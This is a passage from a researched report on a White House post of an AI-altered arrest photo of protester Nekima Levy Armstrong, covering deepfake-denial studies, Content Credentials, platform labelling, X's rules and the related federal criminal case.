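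Both rebuttals raised support for the politician when used against written reports. Across four of the experiments, the average increase was 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even voters from the other party became slightly less opposed.

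The rebuttals mostly failed against video. Two experiments tested both rebuttals against video versions of the scandals, and only one of the four tests found a significant gain in support. In November 2022, attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the same rebuttal had no significant effect in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, so the dividend may be growing as people learn what the technology can do. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan loyalties were probably stronger.

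The researchers expected video to be harder to dismiss because people tend to believe what they see and hear. They also mention that differences in the wording of the rebuttals could explain the result. The politician only had to deny a written story, but had to claim that a video was a deepfake, which is harder to believe.

The study did not test photographs, so it is unclear how well claims that a genuine photo is fake would work. A photo is visual evidence, like a video, which might make such claims less effective. But people are poor at telling real photos from fake ones and may know it, so the claims might work better for photos than for videos. The rumours about the real picture of Mitch McConnell in July suggest that some people are quick to believe such claims.

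It is less clear whether the tactic works because fakes are so common. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. It beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations and the plain denial by 0.06, but the second difference was not statistically significant. Claiming that something is a deepfake may be little more than a new form of ordinary political denial. Alternatively, plain denials may have become more effective because people know that fakes exist. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

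Reassuringly, the rebuttals in the five experiments had no significant effect on trust in the media compared with silence, perhaps because only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with. Schiff and colleagues also report that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gains in another experiment. These findings all concern a single false claim about a politician who had left office, and repeated claims from a president might have a larger effect.

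Clark and Lewandowsky also put false warnings on the real video of Carter, saying it was fake. The share of viewers who found him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. So the false warning protected a guilty man to some extent, but about two thirds of viewers still believed what they had seen. With the vegan influencer, the false warning lowered the share only from 83.3% to 78.9%.

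The general warning is closer to the situation Srinivasan described, since it told people only that deepfakes exist. It didn't make them more likely to think Carter's real confession was fake, but it lowered their average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, as if they had become less willing to rely on video at all. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes a similar problem. Its participants watched four authentic videos and one deepfake after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and no other video, and nearly half wrongly labeled more than one video as fake.

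Doubt about real events is widespread. A poll in the spring of 2026 found that 30% of Americans thought at least one of the three attempts on Trump's life was staged, according to Michigan Public's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure* (2026). The latest was a shooting at the Washington Hilton during the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 24% of the 1,000 adults in the poll called that incident fake, 45% called it legitimate and 32% were unsure. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, which commissioned the poll, said that people across the political spectrum increasingly distrust both the administration and the media while trusting unverified claims online.

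These figures are little evidence about the effects of synthetic media. A staged shooting requires actors and accomplices rather than an image generator, and people suspected governments of staging events long before AI. The poll also has no earlier figure for comparison. It does show that distrust can hurt an administration when it is telling the truth. Schiff and colleagues raise the similar possibility that denials may not help politicians who have to rebut actual deepfakes. The White House was in that position in September, when it correctly called the kissing picture of Trump fake after having posted altered photographs of its own.

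In January, Levy Armstrong's supporters answered the altered photo with more than seven minutes of continuous video. Based on these results, people are least willing to dismiss that kind of evidence.

### The darkened skin

The New York Times noticed that Levy Armstrong's skin looks darker in the White House's version. Levy Armstrong compared the edit to the racist caricatures of the segregation era. Gloria Browne-Marshall, a law professor at John Jay College in New York, also read it as racial propaganda. Both women are interpreting the picture's meaning and the tradition it belongs to, so a viewer can agree with them without knowing what the editor was thinking.

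Nobody has established that the darkening was deliberate. The editor could have asked for it, or could have asked only for tears and either missed the side effect or noticed it and left it in. Only the original request, or testimony from whoever wrote it, could settle the question.

The experiments on belief and trust described above can't show how changing a person's skin tone affects viewers, because none of them varied it. Spearing and colleagues did vary a cue to ethnicity by having the same woman accuse the politician in either a British or an Indian accent. Earlier research had led them to expect that British listeners would trust the Indian accent less, but the listeners found it slightly more credible, which is a reason not to guess at the effect of skin tone. Spearing and colleagues suspect that listeners could hear the flaws in a synthetic British voice more easily because they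 knew the accent better.

To isolate how the darkened skin affects people's judgment of Levy Armstrong, researchers would have to show one group the altered photo as the White House posted it and another group a copy with the tears but her original skin tone. Finding no difference between the groups wouldn't invalidate her complaint, because a government picture that resembles a racist caricature is insulting even if it changes nobody's opinion of the person in it.

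## Whether labels and platform rules would help

A label could have been added to the altered photo when the editor saved the file, when the White House uploaded it to X, or when X displayed it in people's feeds. The editing tool has to attach the label, X has to keep it, and X or its users have to put it where viewers will notice it. As far as anyone outside the White House can tell, only X's users took any of these steps in January.

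### How Content Credentials record an edit

Content Credentials are signed metadata stored in a picture's file. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations began developing the standard in 2021, and an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), now oversees it.

Suppose a photographer's camera and editing program both support the C2PA standard. When she takes a picture, the camera records statements about it, called assertions, such as the camera model and the time. It also computes a hash of the image, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The camera lists the assertions and the hash in a claim, which it signs with a secret cryptographic key. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the assertions, claim and signature together a manifest.

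When she exports an edited version, the program adds a second manifest that describes the changes and refers back to the first. Because signing is slow, C2PA recommends making a new manifest only at significant moments like these, so the history won't list every brush stroke. If a generative tool made the change, the manifest can record that too.

Anyone can then load the file into a checker, such as the public Content Credentials inspection page. According to C2PA, the checker first validates the signature and its certificate, then the individual assertions. If somebody changed the picture after the last signature, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

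A successful check of a photo's credential shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the picture is true. The White House could have signed the altered photo itself, using software that let it leave the edit out of the record, and the credential would still have correctly named the White House as the source.

Nobody has established which tool the editor used, so it is unknown whether the altered photo ever had a credential. Files from ChatGPT and Gemini carry them, according to IPTC, the standards body for news media metadata. But somebody also put a caption across the picture, and if they used a program that doesn't support the standard, or worked from a screenshot, any credential would have been lost before the photo reached X. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore describes the system as a register of origins that works only if the creator agrees to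 be tracked, and a person making a deepfake in bad faith has good reason to refuse.

### What happens when someone uploads the file

Even if a creator attaches a credential, uploading the image can remove or invalidate it. The software that platforms use to compress pictures often discards the metadata. If a platform kept the manifest but compressed the image again, the hash would no longer match the image. Metadata can also be lost before upload. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested AI-made files and found that saving a video to a laptop before uploading it removed the metadata that many platforms rely on, as did cropping.

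In October 2025, The Washington Post posted a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on eight large platforms, including X, after confirming that it carried Content Credentials. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to open (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). X, then called Twitter, had belonged to the coalition behind the standard until Elon Musk bought the company.

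As a partial fix, a service can store the manifest in a central registry, along with a fingerprint of the picture that survives compression and modest cropping. A checker can then compute a file's fingerprint and look up the missing manifest. According to ImgKey, an unofficial guide to the standard, this can work even after a platform has stripped the manifest from the file. But it might work badly for a picture like the altered photo. Only the face and the caption differ from Noem's version, so a fingerprint loose enough to recognise a cropped copy might match both. An invisible watermark such as SynthID avoids the lookup, but it also has trouble with small edits.

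The platforms that have promised to label AI content also fail to label much of it. In its first audit, Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator didn't test X.

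Much of this failure comes from ordinary incompatibility between companies' systems. IPTC found that Meta's image generator writes its AI notice in one metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in a C2PA manifest. Instagram seems to read the first kind and LinkedIn the second. Pinterest reads both but couldn't interpret Google's more complicated version. The C2PA standard doesn't prevent this because it defines how credentials are built and checked but leaves companies to decide how to use them (C2PA, 2025). None of these files came from someone trying to hide anything, so labels presumably fail more often when people intend to deceive.

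### Carrasco's forecast

Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, told Huamani in January 2026 that recording a picture's origin in its metadata could be a step towards a solution. But he didn't expect C2PA, a system for doing this, to be widely adopted for at least another year. Almost a year later, it doesn't seem to be.

TikTok announced on 10 July that it was joining the C2PA steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). But membership is a poor guide to how consistently a company applies the C2PA standard. Meta is also on the committee, and in May the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, expressed concern about reports that Meta was applying the standard inconsistently even to output from its own AI tools.

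Apple took its own approach in September with Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The sensor signs the raw pixels before any software can alter them. The owner can later have Apple's servers check that signature and produce a viewable picture signed by Apple. If the owner edits the normal photo, the reference version still shows what the sensor captured. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls it the most reliable approach yet for establishing that a photo shows reality. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that someone could use the mode to photograph a screen.

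A signed original would have been useful in January if Noem had not posted the unaltered photo, because whoever held it could have proved what Levy Armstrong's face looked like. But a signed original can't put a warning on someone else's altered copy, and it helps only if its holder wants to publish it.

Platforms have moved towards labels that don't depend on the uploader's honesty. YouTube now labels AI-made videos automatically, without reducing their reach or earnings, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Meta went further on 2 December. Unlabelled photorealistic AI images can now lose their place in Facebook's and Instagram's recommendations, as unlabelled AI video and audio already could, EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reported. KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026)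 adds that the rule covers real pictures edited with AI, and that a post can return to recommendations once it has a label.

### X's rule on manipulated media

X already had a rule that seems to fit the altered photo. *Authenticity* (2025), X's current policy, forbids manipulated media that may cause "widespread confusion on public issues", affect public safety or do serious harm. The alteration must be significant and deceptive, and must fundamentally change the meaning. X's examples include visual information added to a picture and fabricated depictions of a real person, and the tears added to the arrest photo fit both.

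The White House's best defence is that the rule covers only media "shared as authentic". X also exempts manipulated media shared "in non-deceptive ways", without defining the phrase, and an official who considers the photo a meme would claim that exemption. An earlier version of the rule, Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy*, generally allowed memes and satire, provided they didn't cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". Under that wording, calling the photo a meme would not have been enough, since nobody could see the edit.

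The sentence about memes does not appear in the current policy. X Corp., which runs the platform, told California's attorney general that it had merged several policies into this one without removing or changing any language, so the sentence was either gone before the merger or deleted afterward. The exemption still depends on whether a post is deceptive, so the argument about the altered photo is much the same.

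X can respond to a violation by limiting a post's reach, requiring its deletion or suspending the account. It reserves the right to do nothing when it can't reliably tell whether media are misleading, but the White House's admission removed that difficulty. There is no public sign that X acted against the post.

Six days after the arrest, Musk shared an announcement that X would put a clear warning on edited visuals used to deceive people. The example showed a "Manipulated Media" tag under a video. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) reported on 29 January that the White House's photo did not have the tag. X had given few details about how the feature worked or when it would arrive, so the tag may have been missing only because the feature wasn't ready.

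X's later measures would have missed the photo too. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* reported that on 3 March X began suspending creators from its payment programme for posting undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict. The altered photo was a still image of an arrest, and there is no reason to think the White House posts for a share of X's advertising money. X also introduced a "Made with AI" switch, but users have to turn it on (Techweez, 2026). In November X was developing automatic labels that explain why the system flagged a post. Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) reports that X relies more on automated tagging because it is much faster, and that false alarms could annoy creators. Nobody has shown whether the system would detect a few tears added to an otherwise real photograph.

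### The Community Note

The label on the photo was a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and X displays under a post. It had appeared by 23 January, but the exact time is unclear. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) reports that the note described the picture as digitally altered and pointed out that the White House had added no disclaimer.

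Any volunteer in the programme can propose a note, and other volunteers rate whether it is helpful. A simple majority isn't enough. X has published the basic method, which predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm calculates these values from everybody's past ratings, so users don't have to say which party they support. If only people on one side like a note, the algorithm attributes their ratings to viewpoint and the helpfulness score stays low. X displays the note only when that score passes a threshold, which usually requires good ratings from people who have disagreed about other notes.

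This makes it hard for one political camp to put a note on the other's posts, so the note on the altered photo probably had some support from people who don't usually side with the White House's critics. The alteration was easy to check because Noem's version was public. A note on a fake with no known original would have been much harder to agree on.

But agreement on a note takes time, and a post spreads fastest in its first hours. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post before its note appeared, but not those who only scrolled past, who are probably the great majority. If the note had appeared at six that evening, for example, the photo's roughly 2.5 million views by the afternoon would all have come without it.

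The same problem arose with other fakes before the 2024 election. Unlabelled posts of a video with an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice received more than 28 million views on X, according to ISD, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation.

### What labels do to viewers

David Rand, who objected to the White House's use of the word "meme", also co-wrote *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which tested the effects of labels in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some saw the post with a small banner label underneath, and others saw it without a label. After a short distracting task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

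The researchers distinguish labels about process, such as "AI-generated", from labels about harm, which warn that a picture could mislead people. The table shows how far belief fell, in standard deviations, compared with the unlabelled post.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| October 2023 | False, according to fact-checkers | −0.23 |
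| October 2023 | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| December 2023 | Altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |
| December 2023 | AI-generated, and could mislead people | −0.34 |

All the labels helped, but not by much. A drop of 0.27 standard deviations is probably about a third of a point on the five-point scale that participants used. In the first experiment, "Manipulated" worked better than "AI-generated". In the second, a label with both kinds of information had a sizeable effect, though no larger than expected from adding the two effects together.

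The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. The "AI-generated" label did not significantly change people's willingness to share a post in either experiment. In October, the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced willingness to share. The effects were smaller in December, and a plain notice that someone had altered the image no longer reduced it significantly. People also share posts that are funny or annoy their opponents, so a supporter who enjoyed the altered photo might share it with any of these labels attached.

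In these surveys, participants reported what they would do. Each saw only one post, yet some failed to notice the banner. More people would probably miss it in a crowded feed.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found that labels changed people's beliefs about how a picture was made but not about whether it was true, and didn't affect their willingness to engage with it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues reported the result in the title from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. That study used written policy arguments, though, which can be sound whoever or whatever wrote them. The result may not apply to a photograph of someone crying, which is evidence only if she did cry.

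An "AI-generated" label can also make people doubt true information. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) traced this to an assumption that AI had done all the work. Most of the altered photo is real, but someone who saw "AI-generated" under it might make the same mistake and conclude that agents had never arrested Levy Armstrong. According to The Debrief, a study of science posts found that the label sometimes made misinformation more credible and correct information less so.

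Broad labels also lump trivial edits together with serious ones. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on photographers' pictures after minimal retouching, or even a crop in Photoshop, and later changed the wording to "AI info". Neither phrase would have shown viewers what was wrong with the altered photo. "Tears added" would have, but a person would have had to write it. The Community Note was the closest thing to such a label.

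### Fakes without a label

People who get used to seeing labels on fakes may start to treat unlabeled pictures as genuine. Wittenberg and colleagues call this "implied authenticity". They didn't test it, and they cite the headline experiments as a reason for doubt. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) make a similar argument against visible labels based on watermarks. They think these labels encourage misplaced trust in unmarked content and don't show whether content is true.

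The size of the effect is uncertain, but trusting unlabelled images would often be a mistake. In March, Instagram left 90 of Indicator's 105 synthetic images unlabelled, and a user who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would have accepted all 90. At LinkedIn's rate, the user would still have accepted a third of the fakes, perhaps with more confidence because LinkedIn labelled most of them.

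Official accounts add to the risk because viewers may assume that a government has checked its own photographs. This is a good argument for labelling pictures from such accounts more reliably, but a weaker one for having no labels, since the altered photo misled people on a platform where they had little reason to expect a label.

### A poster who admits the edit

Most labelling systems help a platform identify synthetic pictures when the people posting them won't admit what they are. X barely needed that help here, because within hours the White House had effectively conceded that it had changed the photo, and journalists had published the original. X could have attached a warning that afternoon without a watermark, a credential or a detector.

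Even after the admission, the White House didn't label or withdraw the picture, though either would have taken only a minute. It therefore wouldn't have turned on a voluntary labeling switch like X's. Content Credentials wouldn't have helped either, because an official who doesn't mind being caught can leave them out instead of forging them.

A penalty like Meta's, which reduces the spread of unlabeled posts, might have done more because it gives even an unapologetic account a reason to add a label. But the White House's followers and people who read the news coverage would still have seen the picture. Some White House staff might also have welcomed a restriction as proof that the platform was against them.

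The most useful measure would have been a prompt, specific warning from X. Evidence from Rand and his colleagues suggests that a warning would have modestly reduced belief in the tears, though studies of deepfakes suggest that the photo would still have influenced some viewers. Even a modest reduction is worthwhile for a post with millions of views. But X would have to enforce its rule against the government's main account, and no change in metadata can make it do that. Laws that require disclosure would put the duty on someone other than X, but they raise constitutional questions.

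The post was apparently still up on 29 January, a week after the arrest, when PetaPixel noted that it lacked the new tag. No later report says whether the White House has deleted it.

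## What courts can do about the altered photo

No court is known to have ruled on the altered photo, and Levy Armstrong would struggle to sue over it. Defence lawyers in the criminal case against her have cited it as a sign of the government's bad faith, which has been its main legal use so far.

### The charges

United States v. Levy Armstrong is before Judge Provinzino, who ordered Levy Armstrong's release in January. The case rests on two sections of the federal criminal code. Section 241 makes it a crime to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" someone exercising a federal right. Section 248, the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, is best known for protecting abortion clinics, but it also makes it a crime to intentionally injure, intimidate or interfere with people at a place of worship by force, the threat of force or physical obstruction.

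The FACE Act defines several of these words narrowly, as 33 defendants point out in their *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two* (2026). Intimidating people means making them reasonably fear bodily harm, and interfering with them means restricting their freedom of movement. Physical obstruction means making it impossible, or unreasonably difficult or dangerous, to get in or out.

On 20 January, prosecutors sought to arrest eight people under both statutes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re. United States of America*. Magistrate Judge Micko found probable cause against only Levy Armstrong, Allen and Kelly, and only for conspiracy. The government asked Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz to review that decision, then asked the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, to order the remaining warrants or issue them itself. Schiltz wrote to the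 appeals court that none of the people the government wanted to arrest had committed violence, and that two were a journalist and his producer. The Eighth Circuit refused the request on 23 January.

Prosecutors then went to a grand jury, which approved both charges against a longer list of people.

| Date in 2026 | Document | People | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Complaint | Eight sought, three approved | Both sought, conspiracy approved |
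| 29 January | Indictment | Nine | Both |
| 26 February | Superseding indictment | 39 | Both, with an injury to a congregant alleged |

The government dropped one defendant, Heather Lewis, in March. The other 38 have pleaded not guilty, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). Levy Armstrong entered her plea on 13 February, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Don Lemon, Nekima Levy Armstrong plead not guilty in church protest* (2026) reported.

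The two counts together carry up to 20 years in prison. The Clearinghouse may have been wrong to describe the FACE Act count in the first indictment as a misdemeanour. The defendants now describe both counts as felonies, and Lemon's own lawyers write that the severity of the charges hasn't increased.

The defendants may have a better chance of dismissal on grounds unrelated to the photo. In a joint motion, they argue that the superseding indictment describes a disruptive protest but alleges no facts that amount to force, a true threat or a blocked exit. The Justice Department's page for possible victims, *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al*, describes a "coordinated takeover-style attack" from which congregants fled in fear. Contributors to Lawfare, a legal analysis site, thought the protest might have broken state or local trespass law but called the federal charges "overreach at best".

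A New Jersey judge, Katharine Hayden, recently read the worship clause much as the defendants do when she dismissed a civil FACE Act suit over a protest outside a synagogue (Higgins, 2026, *US judge tosses Trump lawsuit targeting pro-Palestinian protesters in NJ*). She wrote that the Act doesn't impose liability for "disruptive, offensive, or hostile advocacy as such". But her decision doesn't bind a court in Minnesota, and she gave the government 30 days to amend its complaint. The St. Paul protesters also went inside the building.

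Levy Armstrong has also challenged one of the threats she is accused of making. According to the indictment, she announced that the time for judgment had come. Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* that her lawyer, in a filing of 10 November, accused prosecutors of paraphrasing the remark inaccurately and taking it out of context. The lawyer pointed to the grand jury testimony of the pastor, who said he had recognised the remark as a quotation from the First Epistle of Peter.

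### Limits on what officials may say about a case

Under Minnesota's rules of professional conduct, lawyers working on a criminal case may not make public statements about it outside court that are substantially likely to prejudice a jury trial. Prosecutors must also avoid needlessly heightening public condemnation of the accused, and must take reasonable care to prevent people assisting or associated with them from doing so. A federal statute requires government lawyers to follow the ethics rules of the state where they work. Under a Justice Department regulation, department staff should not release photographs of a defendant unless doing so serves a law enforcement purpose.

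Whether these rules apply depends on the speaker's job. Bondi is a lawyer, and her name is on the first indictment, so the rules plausibly covered her announcement of the arrest. Noem ran a different department, which the Justice Department's regulation doesn't cover. Dorr and his colleagues are press staff who don't represent the government in court. A defence lawyer could argue that they were "associated" with the prosecutors because they publicised the arrest with a picture from federal agents. Prosecutors would reply that they don't supervise the White House and couldn't have stopped the post.

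A judge can go further than the ethics rules. In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the Supreme Court told trial judges to protect defendants from prejudicial publicity, if necessary by restricting what lawyers, parties, witnesses and officials say. In October 2025, Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Tennessee ordered Justice Department and Homeland Security employees to stop making prejudicial statements about Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported and then charged with a crime. Extending such an order to the president's spokespeople would lead to a dispute over the separation of powers, and the order would restrain only future posts.

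If Levy Armstrong's case reaches a jury, the words around the altered photo could do more harm than the added tears. Even if jurors believed she had cried, that wouldn't show whether she had threatened anyone or blocked a door. But the caption blamed her for "church riots", and Dorr's reply called the people under arrest perpetrators. The usual remedy is a mild one in which the judge asks potential jurors what they have seen, excuses those who can't set it aside and instructs the rest to ignore it.

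Minnesota judges have occasionally done more. In June 2026 Judge John Tunheim dismissed another defendant's case with prejudice, which means prosecutors can't bring it again. Senior officials and federal agencies had announced arrests and posted booking photos while the cases were sealed. Tunheim found that the posts had violated a court order, probably broken the Justice Department's own policies and undermined the presumption of innocence. Georgia Fort's lawyers describe the ruling in *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (Walker, Ebert and colleagues, 2026). They count a case before Magistrate Judge Elizabeth Cowan Wright as a second dismissal, but they also cite her decision as a report and recommendation, which a district judge would normally have to adopt.

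This is the most promising precedent for Levy Armstrong, because her case also seems to have been under seal when officials posted her picture. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket shows that the government asked a magistrate judge to unseal the case on 23 January, the day after the posts. According to Fort's motion, an earlier defence filing sets out the same violations in this case. But the argument would apply as much to Bondi's announcement and the original photo as to the altered one, so the added tears would hardly matter.

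### How the defence has used the photo

After the White House posted the picture, New York defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman said he would use it as evidence that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby, another New York defence lawyer, expected neither a dismissal nor any meaningful sanction. Both forecasts have been right so far, and they don't conflict, because Lichtman was describing what a lawyer would try and Kuby was predicting what a judge would do.

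Levy Armstrong's lawyers used the photo within about ten days, in a request to lift the conditions of her release. According to Gottfried, Micko's first conditions required her to stay away from Cities Church, avoid contact with possible victims or witnesses, and get approval before leaving Minnesota. Co-defendants released on 30 January had lighter conditions. Her lawyers argued that "there is no rational basis" for treating her differently, since she had lived in Minnesota for 23 years, ran two businesses there and had no substantive criminal record. They also complained that the ban on guns in her home deprived her husband of his Second Amendment rights.

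The filing used the photo to explain the difference. It suggested that the judge had been easier on the others because events in the week after her release had shown the court the government's bad faith. It accused the White House of making it "falsely appear that she was crying and making her face darker", as quoted in Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*.

This was a modest and sensible use of the photo, because the judge didn't have to decide who had altered it or why. The rest of the request didn't depend on the photo, and no ruling on the request has been reported. Kelly, who was arrested on the same day, later had his own conditions partly loosened. The government appealed, and the court rejected the appeal in April, according to *United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' tracker of the main filings.

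Fort, an independent journalist who livestreamed the protest, cited the photo in an August motion. In a footnote, her lawyers accuse the government of staging and filming arrests, distributing the footage and, in Levy Armstrong's case, altering it first. They contrast this with the charges against Fort, whom they say the government is punishing for covering the same protest. The comparison takes up only two sentences of the 55-page document.

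### The test for vindictive prosecution

A prosecution is vindictive if the government brings it to punish someone for exercising a legal right. The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids this, even if the defendant could have been convicted. The Eighth Circuit allows defendants to prove vindictiveness in two ways, and Fort's motion lays out both.

A defendant can prove vindictive prosecution directly, with objective evidence that the prosecutor had an improper motive. The evidence can be circumstantial, but the burden is on the defendant. Alternatively, the defendant can show a reasonable likelihood of vindictiveness in the context of the whole proceedings. The court then presumes vindictiveness, and the government has to point to objective events that explain the charges otherwise.

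Defendants rarely win claims of vindictive prosecution. These claims typically arise when prosecutors add charges after a defendant exercises a right, such as appealing, because that sequence is suspicious. A defendant challenging the first charge has no earlier one to compare it with. Lemon's lawyers admit in *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* that few defendants in the Eighth Circuit have succeeded at that stage, but they argue that his case is unprecedented. In its prosecution of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, the government argued that a defendant claiming vindictive prosecution faces "a heavy burden" and can meet it only in the narrowest circumstances (*United States' Response and Objection to the Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*).

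Getting evidence from the government is easier than getting a dismissal. A defendant who alleges specific facts that raise a "significant doubt" about the government's motive can obtain discovery (access to the government's documents) and possibly a hearing. Both Fort and Lemon ask for this as a fallback. Discovery is also one of the few ways the public might learn who altered the photo, if a judge thought White House messages about the arrest were relevant. The White House would probably claim they were privileged.

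### What Fort and Lemon argue

Lemon's motion relies on a different White House post. On 30 January, after agents arrested Lemon in Los Angeles, the White House account posted his picture with the words "When life gives you lemons". His lawyers treat the joke as part of a "humiliation ritual". They also quote Trump calling him a "loser" and a "lightweight", and Bondi saying she didn't care whether he was "a failed CNN journalist". Harmeet Dhillon, who then ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, vowed to pursue the case "to the ends of the earth".

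Some of these remarks are better evidence of motive than the altered photo. Bondi and Dhillon's names are on the first indictment, and they made several of the remarks before the grand jury issued it. They were also talking about Lemon's journalism, which he says the Constitution protects.

Fort's strongest evidence concerns the government's applications for search warrants. Her lawyers count at least fifteen sworn applications in which a Homeland Security agent wrote that she had chanted with the protesters, and they report that the government later admitted this was false. In the motion, they also say that video disproves allegations in the superseding indictment, such as that she blocked a van. In a criminal case, a false statement in a sworn application is more serious than a false picture on X because it can mislead a judge who is deciding whether to allow a search.

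Levy Armstrong is in a harder position than Fort and Lemon, who say they were reporting. Prosecutors allege that she helped organise the protest, and she has to argue that the government is punishing her for her views on ICE and not for what she did inside the church.

The altered photo gives her some help with that. It appeared a week before the indictment, but two days after prosecutors had asked for a warrant, and a judge had already found probable cause against her. No one has shown that the people who posted it had a say in the charges. Lemon's lawyers answer that last problem by citing a 1987 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, which observed that the Supreme Court looks at the conduct of the government as a whole, not at one prosecutor's feelings. Judges in Minnesota don't have to follow that decision.

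The caption may help her defence more than the added tears. By calling her a "far-left agitator", the White House made her politics part of the announcement of her arrest. The tears show contempt, but officials can feel contempt for someone they sincerely believe is guilty. The tears also show that officials were willing to misrepresent the arrest, which could weaken the presumption of regularity, the courts' usual assumption that officials do their jobs properly. Calling the picture a meme doesn't help the government, because a joke at the expense of someone under arrest is close to what the defence is trying to prove.

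A challenge to a first charge can succeed, as it did in May 2026, when Crenshaw dismissed the charges against Abrego Garcia as vindictive. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* opens with a 1940 warning by Robert Jackson, then attorney general, about prosecutors who pick the person first and the crime second, and adds, "That is the situation here." But Abrego Garcia had sued over his deportation before the government charged him, which gave the judge a clear sequence of events. The government also failed to rebut the presumption of vindictiveness at a hearing. Levy Armstrong was arrested four days after a protest that prosecutors say was itself the crime, so the timing fits either side's explanation.

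### Rulings up to December 2026

Provinzino has not ruled on any of the main motions to dismiss, as far as public reports show. The rulings so far have mostly concerned evidence. In May a judge ordered the government to hand over unredacted material after defence lawyers complained that it had deleted the names of officers and witnesses, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Judge Orders Unredacted Discovery in Cities Church Protest Case* (2026). In June Micko refused to give the defendants grand jury records. After they objected, the district court decided to examine such material privately, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order for In Camera Review*.

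On 31 August the defendants filed a batch of joint motions, including one alleging vindictive and selective prosecution. Selective prosecution means charging some people and sparing others who did the same thing, for an improper reason such as their politics. The defendants claim the government singled them out under the FACE Act, MPR News reports. Levy Armstrong and 30 others also argued that their protest was "pure speech and assembly", according to The Daily Signal's *Does the First Amendment Give You the Right to Disrupt a Church*. The government opposed both arguments in a filing on 16 October, according to NACDL.

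The court scheduled four hearings between 3 and 10 November on more than 60 motions. Combs (2026) reported in *Cities Church Protest* that defence lawyers called the charges politically motivated and prosecutors disagreed. Hoggard (2026) reported in *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest* that the two journalists were still asking for dismissal on 9 November. After the first hearing, Levy Armstrong accused the prosecutors of "a lack of integrity" and called the charges a targeted attack.

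If Provinzino finds that the indictment doesn't describe a crime, Levy Armstrong would win, and the judge may never need to decide why the government brought the charges. The altered photo would remain a detail in motions filed by other people.

### Suing the government for libel

A private person who faked a photograph of a lawyer sobbing would risk a defamation suit, but the federal government has protected itself from one. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States over many wrongs by its employees, excludes any claim arising out of libel or slander.

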